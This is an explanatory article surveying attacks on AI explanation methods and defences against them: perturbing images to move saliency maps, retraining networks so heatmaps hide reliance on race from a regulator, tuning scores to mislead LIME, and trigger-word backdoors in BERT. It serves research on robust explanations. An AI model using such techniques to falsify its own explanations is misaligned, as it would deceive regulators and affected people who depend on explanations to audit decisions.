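# Attacks on AI explanations, and how they differ from adversarial methods in human-centred design

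## What an AI explanation is and who might want to falsify it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain why a model gave a particular output. Many models now in use, such as deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees, carry out so many operations that nobody can read the reasons for a decision off their parameters. Some researchers respond by building models simple enough to inspect directly. Others keep the complicated model and compute a post-hoc explanation, which accounts for an output after the fact without changing the model. Post-hoc explanations appeal to companies because they put no limit on the model's complexity and do not oblige the owner to disclose it. However, the decision and the explanation come from two separate calculations, so they can disagree, either by accident or because somebody has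 made them disagree.

Since about 2019, researchers have developed many ways to falsify AI explanations. An explanation attack makes an explanation misleading by deliberately changing the input, the model, the data behind the explanation or the explanation itself. The technical literature calls this work adversarial in the computer security sense, meaning that there is an attacker to resist. Adversarial design, by contrast, deliberately invites dispute and disagreement, and need not involve an attack. Both senses matter to human-centred design, which starts from the needs and situations of the people affected and involves them in the work. Someone whose loan application a machine has rejected has reason to fear a falsified explanation, and would also benefit from a system that lets people argue back.

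### One refused loan, explained twice

Suppose a bank's model gives each loan applicant a score from 0 to 100, and the bank lends to those who score 70 or above. One applicant earns £30,000 a year, owes £10,000 and scores 40, so the bank refuses the loan.

Income and debts are the model's features, or inputs. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its influence on a single output. Here the numbers are −35 for income and −15 for debts, compared with an applicant who earns £50,000, owes nothing and scores 90. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, express this kind of result in ordinary language by saying that Mr Smith's low income was relevant to the refusal.

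A counterfactual explanation instead describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this form for automated decisions. In its example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have got it with £45,000. The same figures would apply at the imaginary bank if each extra £1,000 of income added two points to this applicant's score. Wachter and colleagues wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, none of which requires describing how the model works internally.

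Wachter and colleagues' ideal is the "closest possible world", the smallest change that produces the wanted result. But several counterfactuals can be true at once. The applicant might also get the loan by clearing the debts and earning £37,000. Which world is closer depends on how one measures the distance between applicants, and they expected the right measure to vary with the case, for instance with what the person can change.

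### How the methods compute their answers

The oldest method relevant here works on images. A network that classifies pictures computes a score for each class, such as "dog". *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains a classification with the gradient of that score, which measures how fast the score would change if each pixel's value changed slightly. Back-propagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradient for every pixel in a single backward pass. The method then takes the absolute values, keeps the largest across the colour channels for each pixel, and draws the result over the picture as a heatmap, called a saliency map.

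The gradient method starts from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear approximation is reasonable close to any one image, and the gradient supplies its weights. The method therefore describes the model only at that image. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, that a feature can matter a great deal and still get a value near zero because the output has levelled off at that point. The gradient can also differ sharply between two images that look the same to a person, and the first attacks on image explanations exploited this.

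LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, makes no use of gradients. The procedure that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) set out in *Why Should I Trust You?* runs as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the input. For a text, delete words at random; for an image, grey out random patches.
2. Put every copy to the model and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
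4. Fit a simple linear model to the weighted answers, with a cap on the number of features it may use.

The explanation consists of the coefficients of a fitted model, which stands in for the original model and is, at best, valid near one case. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that there may be no faithful explanation of this form if the original model is strongly non-linear even close to that case.

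SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes its rule for sharing out credit from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is the average amount by which the profit rises when that employee joins, over all the groups of colleagues who might already be there. For a model, the features are the employees and the output is the profit. The difficulty is that most models cannot run with a feature missing. SHAP therefore fills the gap with a value from another record, and the records that supply such values are the reference data. For the refused applicant and a single reference record, the model has to score four applications:

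| Application | Income | Debts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference record | £50,000 | none | 90 |
| Hybrid: applicant's income, reference debts | £30,000 | none | 60 |
| Hybrid: reference income, applicant's debts | £50,000 | £10,000 | 80 |
| Applicant | £30,000 | £10,000 | 40 |

If the applicant's income replaces the income in the reference record first, the score falls by 30, and replacing the debts then lowers it by another 20. If the debts are replaced first, the score falls by 10, and replacing the income then lowers it by 40. The averages are 35 for income and 15 for debts, which add up to the whole gap between 90 and 40. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given way of representing missing features, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The attributions must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature must not lose credit when the model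 changes in a way that increases that feature's contribution.

The number of hybrids doubles with each added feature, so twenty features require more than a million. Kernel SHAP, the version of the method that works with any model, tests only a sample of them and estimates the Shapley values with a weighted regression like LIME's, but with different weights.

Practitioners normally average over many reference records, and the choice of records matters. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with somebody who also earns £30,000 but has no debts. That person scores 60. Income now gets an attribution of zero and debts get −20, though neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect in a model that multiplies two numbers. They use another attribution method, integrated gradients, to explain the output for the input (1, 1). The two numbers share the credit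 equally when the reference is (0, 0), but the second gets all of it when the reference is (1, 0). Both results are correct, because they compare the input with different references.

A second complication is that hybrids can be unrealistic. Combining a 22-year-old applicant's age with the employment history of a reference record may produce a 22-year-old who has held the same job for thirty years. An input like this, unlike any real data, is called off-manifold. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses an average over the values that are plausible given what is known about the person, but they allowed features to be treated as independent because that average is hard to compute. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a height of 5.879 feet. A dataset will contain hardly anybody else of exactly that height from whom to take the missing values. They also see a use for unrealistic hybrids.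 Because body weight and body mass index go together, an explanation based only on realistic combinations can attribute the output to one of them when the model uses only the other. Unrealistic combinations separate the two, which helps a developer looking for a fault.

LIME, the usual form of SHAP and searches for counterfactuals all query the model on invented inputs, such as applicants who do not exist. A gradient saliency map needs no input other than the real image, but it does need access to the network's internals, whereas anyone who can submit inputs and read the outputs can use LIME or Kernel SHAP. An attacker can exploit either approach. For example, a model's owner who can tell invented records from real ones can make the model treat the two differently.

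### What counts as an attack

Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, use a compact notation for explanations and attacks on them. The model is f, the input is x, and the output is f(x). The explanation method is g, and the explanation is written g(f, x) because it depends on both the model and the input. (In the LIME and SHAP papers, g has a narrower meaning, the fitted linear model.) An ordinary adversarial example changes x slightly so that f(x) is wrong. An explanation attack, in its basic form, makes g(f, x) very different while keeping f(x) nearly the same. If the attacker replaces the input x with x′, then f(x) ≈ f(x′) but g(f, x) ≠ g(f, x′). If the attacker instead replaces the model f with f′, the explanations change but the outputs on real cases hardly do, so testing the model's accuracy won't reveal the attack.

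Baniecki and Biecek's 2023 survey covers more than 50 papers on attacks, defences and the related manipulation of fairness measures. They credit Ghorbani, Abid and Zou's *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019) with the first explicit attack on an explanation method.

### Who can change what

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), sorts attacks by whether the attacker gets access to the input, the model or the whole system.

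An attacker with access to the input alters the picture or record before the model processes it, usually by too little for a person to notice. This attacker is typically an outsider who submits material to a system that other people run. One reason to falsify the explanation as well is that security researchers have hoped to use explanations to detect tampering. If the attacker can alter only a small patch of an image, an accurate heatmap will tend to highlight that patch and reveal the attack, so the attacker designs the patch to mislead the model without showing up on the heatmap.

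An attacker with access to the model can adjust its weights or build a replacement from scratch. Developers have this access, as do contractors who train models for others. The altered model has to pass any tests run before it is used, and Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish two standards. It may only need to be about as accurate as an honest model, which leaves it free to get different cases wrong, or it may have to give the same answer as the honest model in nearly every case, including the mistakes. An attacker can also change the model indirectly by poisoning its training data. Noppel and Wressnegger considered it an open question how important this route is for explanations, though Baniecki and Biecek list some examples.

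The explanation provider, the party that supplies the explanation, such as the bank, controls the whole system. It can therefore let one model make the decisions and explain a different one. The decisions need no disguise, since the original model still makes them. Noppel and Wressnegger's scheme has no separate entry for the reference data behind SHAP, but tampering with those data probably belongs here too, because the party that computes the explanation usually chooses them. The roles also overlap in practice. A bank that builds its own model is both developer and explanation provider, which Bordt and colleagues treat as the typical case.

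Attackers differ in their aims and in the access they need. A bank with something to hide wants to keep its decisions but change the reasons given for them. An outsider may want a wrong output with an explanation that looks normal, or may want to change both, so that a false reason accompanies the wrong output. Noppel and Wressnegger count all of these as attacks that take explanations into account. The false explanation may be anything that differs enough from the true one, a particular picture the attacker has chosen, or a transformation of the true explanation, such as a heatmap with its bright and dark areas swapped. Some attackers need to know every weight in the network, while others need only to query it.

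### Shared and opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues ask whether the people on either side of an explanation want the same thing. In a cooperative context they do, such as when developers debug their own model or a company works with doctors on a system for detecting skin cancer. Ribeiro and colleagues' tests of LIME provide another example. They used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and that was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Anybody who hoped to use the classifier would want to know this.

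In an adversarial context, the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposed interests. The standard example is a refused loan. The applicant may want to show that the decision was discriminatory, while the bank would prefer a decision that nobody can contest. The bank's reasons for withholding information can be legitimate, and Wachter and colleagues mention trade secrets, other people's privacy, and the worry that applicants will game the system. They hoped that counterfactual explanations would reconcile these interests by telling the applicant something useful without disclosing the model. Bordt and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They argue that so many different explanations can fit one decision that the provider can pick a convenient one.

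Opposed interests do not prove misconduct. A bank may explain its decisions honestly even when doing so is against its interests, and a stranger may tamper with an image in a hospital where the company and the doctors have no conflict. The context does affect who can defend against an attack. The defences that Noppel and Wressnegger catalogue, such as checking the training data, hardening the model and monitoring it in use, are all steps for whoever builds or runs the system. A hospital can take these steps against the stranger, but a refused applicant would have to rely on the bank to take them against itself.

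## Changing an image so that its explanation changes

An attacker who can alter an image, but not the network that classifies it, can still change the explanation. Suppose a hospital's network labels a tissue sample as malignant and produces a saliency map showing which part of the image most influenced the label. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou warned in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017; published at a conference in 2019) that a doctor might use such a map to choose where to take a biopsy. If an attacker moves the map's bright area without changing the diagnosis, a hospital that checks only its diagnoses will not detect the attack.

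### The first attack, step by step

Ghorbani and colleagues search for a small change δ to the image x that makes the explanation g(f, x + δ) as different as possible from the original g(f, x). No pixel value may change by more than ε, and the predicted class must stay the same.

The attacker also has to decide what "different" means, and the paper tries three definitions. The top-k attack reduces the combined importance of the k pixels that originally mattered most. The mass-centre attack pushes the heatmap's centre of gravity as far as it will go, and the targeted attack raises the importance of a region that the attacker has picked. All three run the same loop:

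1. Start from the original image.
2. Work out for every pixel whether a higher or a lower value would increase the chosen difference.
3. Move every pixel a small fixed step in that direction.
4. Pull back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value.
5. Repeat (300 times in the experiments), then keep the image with the largest difference among those that still get the original label.

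The label matters only in the last step, as a filter. The second step is difficult because many image networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The graph of a ReLU is two straight lines, so its slope is constant on each side of the kink where they meet. A gradient map built from such slopes doesn't show the attacker which way to change the image. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a softplus, a similar curve with the kink rounded off. They compute the steps on this modified network and test the finished image on the original.

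They attacked 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had labelled correctly. They mainly measured how many of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000 afterwards. Random noise of 8 units per pixel, apparently on the usual scale from 0 to 255, reduced the average overlap to below 30% for all three explanation methods. The top-k and mass-centre attacks changed the explanations far more than noise of the same size, without changing the label or significantly changing the confidence. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image, was the hardest method to attack.

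The overlap figure probably exaggerates the change a viewer would notice, since random noise scrambled the ranking of pixels but left the overall shape of the heatmap much the same. The shift in the heatmap's centre of gravity matched visible change better, and the mass-centre attack shifted it furthest. In one targeted example, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck while the heatmap shifted to a cloud above the truck.

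The same paper attacks influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that affected it most. The network distinguished roses from sunflowers. After a change of 8 units per pixel, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. For one sunflower image, the method returned sunflowers and yellow petals before the attack and pink and red roses after it, although the network had become more confident that the picture showed a sunflower.

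### Making the heatmap show a chosen picture

The top-k and mass-centre attacks spoil a heatmap without giving the attacker much say over the result. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, let the attacker choose the whole map. With t for the target map and x′ for the altered image, their attack adjusts the pixels to make this sum small:

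‖g(f, x′) − t‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

The first term measures how far the new heatmap is from the target. The second measures how far the network's outputs have moved, and γ sets the balance between the two. This constrains the output more than the first attack does, because it keeps the probabilities of all the classes close to their original values and not only the winning label the same. The formula does not explicitly limit the change to the image, but the altered images were very similar to the originals.

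Dombrowski and colleagues attacked six explanation methods on a standard network, VGG-16, using 100 pairs of ImageNet pictures for each method. They altered one picture in each pair so that its heatmap reproduced the other's. In one example, a photograph of a dog produced the heatmap of a cat. In another, the heatmap spelled out a sentence stating that the explanation was manipulated. The network's classification never changed, and the median change in its outputs was around a thousandth. Attacks on three other network designs gave comparable results.

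Only one of the six methods outputs the plain gradient. The attack also worked on another, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the units.

### Why a small change is enough

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the effect with second derivatives. A small change δ to the image changes the gradient by roughly Hδ, where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the score. A linear model has H = 0, so its explanation does not change. The simplest model that an attacker can exploit applies a curve q to a weighted sum of the pixels, so its score is q(w·x). Every pixel's importance then changes by the same proportion, (w·δ) × q″/q′.

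The attacker makes w·δ large by changing each pixel by ε, with the same sign as the pixel's weight, so that w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weight vector has length 1 and all the weights are equal, that sum is the square root of the number of pixels. It is 10 for an image of 100 pixels and 100 for one of 10,000, so the same invisible change per pixel makes w·δ ten times as large in the larger image. This fits the finding that small CIFAR-10 images resisted the attack better than ImageNet photographs.

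In that simple model, the change to the image that most disturbs the explanation also most disturbs the prediction, which would make a stealthy attack difficult. In deeper networks, the two changes can point in nearly perpendicular directions, so an attacker can alter the explanation without altering the prediction much.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same thing geometrically. All the images that get a given score form a surface, much as all the points at one height form a contour line on a map. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. An attacker who keeps the score constant is walking along the contour, and the gradient swings round quickly only where the contour bends sharply. For gradients scaled to length 1, they prove that

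change in explanation ≤ (largest curvature) × (distance along the surface) ≤ βC × (distance along the surface).

Here C depends on the network's weights, and β is the sharpness of its softplus units. As β goes to infinity, a softplus becomes a ReLU. The contours then have corners, and the bound no longer limits the change.

A model with two inputs can show how a small change to the input changes the explanation but not the output. Let f = max(x₁, x₂), which equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (0.51, 0.50) the output is 0.51 and the gradient is (1, 0), so only the first input appears to matter. At (0.50, 0.51) the output is still 0.51, but the gradient is (0, 1). The contour for 0.51 has a right-angled corner at (0.51, 0.51), and the two points lie on either side of it. They are 0.014 apart in a straight line, or 0.02 along the contour.

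Replacing the ReLU with the softplus (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), where z = x₁ − x₂, gives a slope of 1/(1 + e^(−βz)). The gradient for x₁ equals this slope, and the gradient for x₂ is one minus it. With β = 10 and z = 0.01, the slope is 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)), or about 0.525. The gradient is therefore about (0.52, 0.48) at the first point and (0.48, 0.52) at the second. Its direction turns by about 6 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for the ReLU.

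| Unit | Gradient at (0.51, 0.50) | Gradient at (0.50, 0.51) | Output at both points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.510 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.513 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.574 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.198 |

As a defence, Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the explanation on a softened copy of the network, with β around 1, and using the original for the decisions. On images they had already manipulated, lowering β restored the original heatmap. They also attacked the softened explanation directly, as an attacker who knew of the defence would, and came much less close to the target map.

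SmoothGrad, an older technique that averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of the image, protected about as well as softening the network. In the two-input example, with suitable noise, x₁ would be larger in 52% of the copies and x₂ in 48%, so the average gradient would match the softplus result. However, SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 copies, while the softened network needs only one forward and one backward pass.

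As the last column of the table shows, the softer the units, the further the softened function departs from the real one, so the heatmap describes something slightly different from the model that made the decision. Using the softened network to make the decisions as well would be much less accurate. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) tried this with a trained network called ResNet-50 in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. Its explanations became almost impossible to change, but its accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing with ten classes, against 77% for the unaltered network.

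Another option is to average the heatmaps of several explanation methods, in the hope that an attack on one won't affect the others. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, count at least 150 methods and note that a defender can choose among them, even at random, which forces the attacker to guess. This probably stops an attacker who has prepared for one method. But someone who can compute gradients through each heatmap can also compute them through the average, and could use that average in place of g in Dombrowski and colleagues' formula. Averaging therefore makes the attack require more computation but doesn't prevent it.

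### Attacks with less access, and on newer models

Both 2019 attacks need the network's gradients, which a company may keep private. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) presents an attack that needs only the predictions and explanations a system returns, and alters the image in a single step.

Suppose the image shows a dog and the network's second guess is "cat". The attacker finds the picture that the network most confidently calls a cat and generates its explanation. The attacker then takes the pixel values that counted most in favour of "cat" and blends them faintly into the same positions in the dog picture. The label stays "dog", but the added values disturb the heatmap. On CIFAR-10, using pixel values from the runner-up class always worked at least as well as using those from any other class.

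Pesce and colleagues tested ImageNet pictures on ResNet-18, a conventional image network, and ViT-B16, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them. They measured the change in each explanation by adding up the changes in all the attributions and dividing by the size of the original explanation, so the result can exceed 100%. The figures below are for one setting, which borrows the top 10% of favourable values at a blending weight of 6%. DeepLIFT SHAP is a version of SHAP for neural networks.

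| Network and explanation | Change in explanation: attack | Change in explanation: random noise | Change in confidence: attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, saliency map | 61.3% | 52.2% | 2.5 points |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 52.8% | 49.9% | 2.3 points |
| ViT-B16, saliency map | 75.4% | 40.7% | 1.8 points |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 109.3% | 56.3% | 2.4 points |

The attack clearly beat noise on the transformer. On ResNet-18 the margin was small, and for DeepLIFT SHAP the noise did better whenever the attacker borrowed only 1% or 5% of the values, which are the least visible settings. The attack also altered the images slightly more than the noise did, by a standard index of visual similarity, so the comparison slightly favours the attack. The attacker also cannot choose what the new heatmap will look like. EXIAA does show that hiding a network's internals is no protection if the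 system gives explanations freely.

The other recent attack targets models that match images with text, of which CLIP is the best known. CLIP turns an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers, measures how well they match, and classifies the image by the best-matching phrase. Comparing a phrase such as "bench" with each patch of the image separately gives a heatmap of where the bench is. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, present X-Shift, an attack that alters the image so that its patches match a different phrase, such as "ground", more closely, while keeping the whole image's match steady. X-Shift follows gradients, as the older attacks do, and after each step it keeps only the largest pixel changes. Attackers can compute these gradients because CLIP's weights are public.

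Babadi and Karimipour ran X-Shift on three sizes of CLIP and three collections of photographs. They measured the overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack by dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k. For two sets of equal size, an overlap of 0.5 means that two-thirds of the original patches remain in the top set. On that basis, the attack replaced about a third of the top patches on ImageNet and only 7% to 16% on Flickr30k, much less than redirecting the whole explanation. Images prepared for one size of CLIP had a weaker effect on the others.

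X-Shift moved no class probability by more than 0.004 on average. This does not establish that the label stayed the same, because conventional attacks in the same paper changed the label while moving the probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061. Two direct comparisons, on images of an aeroplane and a cat, are better evidence. In both, X-Shift preserved the label and changed the pixels far less than the conventional attacks, which changed the label every time.

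A test of the attack's components is harder to reconcile with its design. Without the term that targets the explanation, the attack changed the top patches more than the full version did, but it did not bring them as close to the chosen phrase.

Attacks on explanations of text have to swap or insert whole words, because an attacker cannot change a word by an invisible amount. The attacker hopes that readers accept the result. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) discusses a version in which the new words change the label but keep a low importance in the explanation, so that a person looking for the cause overlooks them. Concept-based explanations estimate how much a class depends on an idea such as "stripes", which somebody has to define by supplying example pictures. An attacker could tamper with those examples as well as with the image being explained.

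### Is the network at fault, or the explanation?

Ghorbani and colleagues object to the usual reading of their results, arguing that the network is fragile rather than the saliency map. A saliency map is meant to measure how sensitive the network is at one particular image, and it does so correctly before and after the attack. The map changes because the network's sensitivity changes. The two-input example supports their argument, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both correct gradients.

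This defence of the explanation method is sound, but it covers only methods with such an exact meaning. Layer-wise relevance propagation is not meant to measure sensitivity to tiny changes, so it is less clear what a correct explanation would be before or after an attack. A doctor who looks at a heatmap wants to know what in the image led to the diagnosis. A heatmap that changes sharply when the image looks the same is a poor answer to that question, even if it describes the gradients correctly. Smoothing steadies the explanation without changing the network, which suggests that the explanation method is partly responsible for the instability.

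If the objection is right and the network is the fragile part, then making it steadier should protect its explanations, even if the training ignores them. Hahnemann and colleagues tested almost exactly this using adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and then train it on the altered images with the correct labels. Three established versions consider only the prediction. For each, they built a counterpart that also penalises changes in the explanation. Since nobody has a correct heatmap to train towards, the counterparts use the original model's heatmap for the unaltered image.

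Ordinary adversarial training worked very well against attacks on explanations and outperformed defences designed for the purpose. It also protected against kinds of attack and target heatmaps that the defender had not anticipated. Its success is good evidence that the fragility lies largely in the network. Training took 91 to 96 seconds, against roughly 600 for the explanation-aware versions. However, every defence tested reduced accuracy on unaltered images by between 5 and 22 percentage points, a loss that a hospital might well refuse to accept. The experiments also cover only one explanation method, GradCAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the activity in a network's last convolutional layer.

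*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related method that trains a network to keep its GradCAM heatmap stable and to concentrate on meaningful parts of the picture. On one set of photographs, its accuracy under attack was 98%, compared with 77% for the best alternative. But those attacks tried to change the prediction, so the result provides little evidence of how well the method resists an attacker who changes the heatmap while keeping the label the same.

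Mehrpanah and colleagues looked for a way to make networks steadier that needs less computation. During training, a network's weights change in steps whose size depends on a setting called the learning rate. Large steps tend to move the network out of solutions where the error rises steeply on all sides and into flatter ones. The researchers prove, under assumptions that include training being nearly finished, that this flatness carries over from the weights to the input image, so the gradients change less when the image changes. The defence is therefore to train with a learning rate close to the highest that remains stable. They call it implicit regularization because the training objective has no term for explanations.

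Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the worst change in the direction of the explanation that an attacker could cause, on a scale from 0 to 2. For ResNet-50, their method reduced the average from 0.61 to 0.10 (roughly from 35 degrees to 6) and raised accuracy from 77% to 83%. Penalising the gradient explicitly did about as well, with 0.11 and 84%, but took about four times as long. Adversarial training reduced the average to 0.21 and, unlike in Hahnemann and colleagues' experiments, did not reduce accuracy. The gain was much smaller for a vision transformer, from 0.11 to 0.07, because its gradients were already fairly steady. This seems at odds with EXIAA's greater success against a transformer, though the two experiments trained their networks differently and measured different things. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on small datasets, so it is not yet known whether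 the method works at the scale of commercial models.

Training that steadies the gradients also fails for a transformer's attention weights, which many people read as an explanation. These weights determine how much each image patch draws on the others, and in the standard design they must add up to one. An attacker can hardly change them if they must stay nearly equal, but may be able to shift the weight to a different patch if nearly all of it can rest on a single one. Higher learning rates allow the weights to become more concentrated, so the training can make them easier to manipulate. Removing the requirement that they add up to one restored the training's benefit in experiments, but only with a suitable choice of other components, and developers who remove it cannot reuse existing trained models.

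### Guarantees against an attacker

The evidence for all these defences comes from tests against particular attacks, so a better attack might defeat them. A certified bound is a mathematical limit that holds for every attack of a given size. Dombrowski and colleagues' inequality is one such bound, but its constant C grows with the weights of every layer, so the limit may be too loose to give much assurance for a deep network.

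Wang and Jia obtain a usable guarantee for text by changing the classifier. Their system makes many copies of a document, hides a random 80% of the words in each, classifies every copy and takes a majority vote. A word's importance depends on how often the copies that include it vote for the winning label. Classification already produces these votes, so the explanation adds only about 0.03 seconds. An altered word appears in only a fifth of the copies and cannot affect the votes of the rest. To overturn the majority, the altered words must change the votes of many of the copies in which they appear, which raises their importance. Wang and Jia calculate the minimum number of altered words that must appear in a list of the most important ones, whichever words the attacker chooses.

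Researchers tested the method on BERT, a widely used language model, by planting trigger words that made the classifier mislabel film reviews. The method's five top-ranked words included 89% of the triggers on average, compared with 49% for Shapley values computed on the underlying model. The share that the method guarantees falls as the attacker changes more words and rises as the list gets longer.

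The guarantee covers an attacker who changes the label and tries to hide the words responsible, but not one who keeps the label and changes only the explanation, as the image attacks do.

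## Retraining a network so that it shows a chosen explanation

Whoever trains the network can falsify the explanations of all images at once, including future ones, whereas an attacker who alters images has to prepare each one separately. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) motivates this attack with the example of a lazy developer who has built a network that predicts people's incomes and finds that it relies on race. A regulator will check the network's accuracy and look for bias in its explanations. Instead of removing the bias, the developer retrains the network until the explanations no longer show it.

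### Moving the heatmap while keeping the accuracy

Heo and colleagues start with a finished network f and train it further, which is known as fine-tuning. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the classification error, C. The attacker adds a penalty, P, for explanations that differ from the ones wanted, and adjusts the weights to make this sum small:

C(f′) + λP(f′)

The setting λ determines how much accuracy the attacker will risk for a better forgery. The formula resembles the one Dombrowski and colleagues used to forge a heatmap, except that the attacker adjusts the network's weights instead of the image's pixels.

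Passive fooling makes the explanations uninformative. In one version, P measures how far each heatmap is from a fixed frame around the edge of the picture, so the retrained network's heatmaps highlight the frame whatever the picture shows. Other versions have the same aims as Ghorbani and colleagues' top-k and mass-centre attacks. Active fooling makes the explanations false by swapping the heatmaps of two classes. Heo and colleagues assembled pictures containing both an elephant and a fire engine, then trained the network so that its heatmap for "elephant" highlighted the fire engine and its heatmap for "fire engine" highlighted the elephant.

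The table gives the accuracy of three standard networks on ImageNet before and after retraining. It also gives the share of 200 test pictures in which the swap succeeded, first for the elephant and then for the fire engine. The researchers chose the threshold for success themselves.

| Network | Original accuracy | After passive fooling | After active fooling | Swap success, layer-wise relevance propagation | Swap success, GradCAM |
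|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 70.4–72.1% | 71.2–71.3% | 94.5%, 95.0% | 1.0%, 70.0% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 73.0–74.7% | 74.7–75.9% | 34.0%, 31.5% | 76.0%, 87.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 72.3–73.7% | 71.7–71.9% | 0%, 0% | 4.0%, 0% |

The attacks reduced accuracy by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points, which a regulator who had never seen the original network could hardly notice. Passive fooling was more reliable than active fooling. It succeeded on more than half of 10,000 test images in 17 of the 18 combinations of network, explanation method and aim, whereas active fooling almost completely failed on DenseNet121.

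Heo and colleagues tested whether retraining had changed what one passively fooled network relied on, which would make its new heatmaps accurate. They disturbed pixels in order of importance, as ranked by a heatmap, and measured how quickly the prediction got worse. Disturbing pixels in the original heatmap's order worsened the original and retrained networks' predictions almost equally, so both relied on much the same parts of the image. Using the new heatmap's order did less damage than using a random order.

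Heo and colleagues argue that a regulator cannot detect the bias without the original model or the training data. But anyone who has the retrained network can use their test to check whether its heatmaps do worse than chance, which suggests that a regulator could detect at least crude forgeries. A developer who expected this check could presumably train the network to pass it too.

Adversarial training, which protects a network against altered images, does little to prevent this kind of forgery. Heo and colleagues also forged the heatmaps of a network trained this way, and the network remained resistant to altered images. SmoothGrad's averaged heatmaps were harder to forge. Forging them convincingly lowered the network's top-5 accuracy by around 10 points. This measure counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses.

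### Hiding a sensitive feature from several methods

*You Shouldn't Trust Me* (Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack meant to let a developer mislead a regulator whichever explanation method the regulator picks. According to *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022), the altered model makes nearly the same predictions as the unfair original, but explanations give low importance to features such as sex, race or skin colour. The attack works on methods that use a network's internals and on methods that only query it.

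Retraining a network to fool one explanation method can also affect others, because many of them depend on gradients in some form. Heo and colleagues found that networks retrained to fool layer-wise relevance propagation often gave false Grad-CAM heatmaps as well, though the reverse was less common.

LIME doesn't use gradients, but it can still be attacked. Noppel's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), describes an attack developed with Hegde and Wressnegger. LIME fits its simple model to the network's scores, while people usually judge a network by its decisions. At a bank that lends to applicants who score 70 or more, scores of 40 and 60 both lead to a refusal. The owner can therefore change the scores on either side of the threshold, and so change the explanation, without changing any decisions. In this way, the attack can suppress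 a sensitive feature's importance in the explanation.

### Why real data leave the explanation open

Even if the attacker has to keep every score the same, and not just every decision, there is usually plenty of room to change the explanation. Suppose a model has two inputs that are equal in every real record, so that x₁ = x₂. The original model is f = x₁. The attacker replaces it with

f′ = x₁ + k(x₁ − x₂).

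The bracket is zero for every real record, so f′ and f agree on real data. But the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (1 + k, −k), and the attacker can choose any k.

| k | f′ simplifies to | Gradient | Output for the real record (3, 3) | Output for the off-manifold input (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁ | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2x₁ − x₂ | (2, −1) | 3 | 5 |
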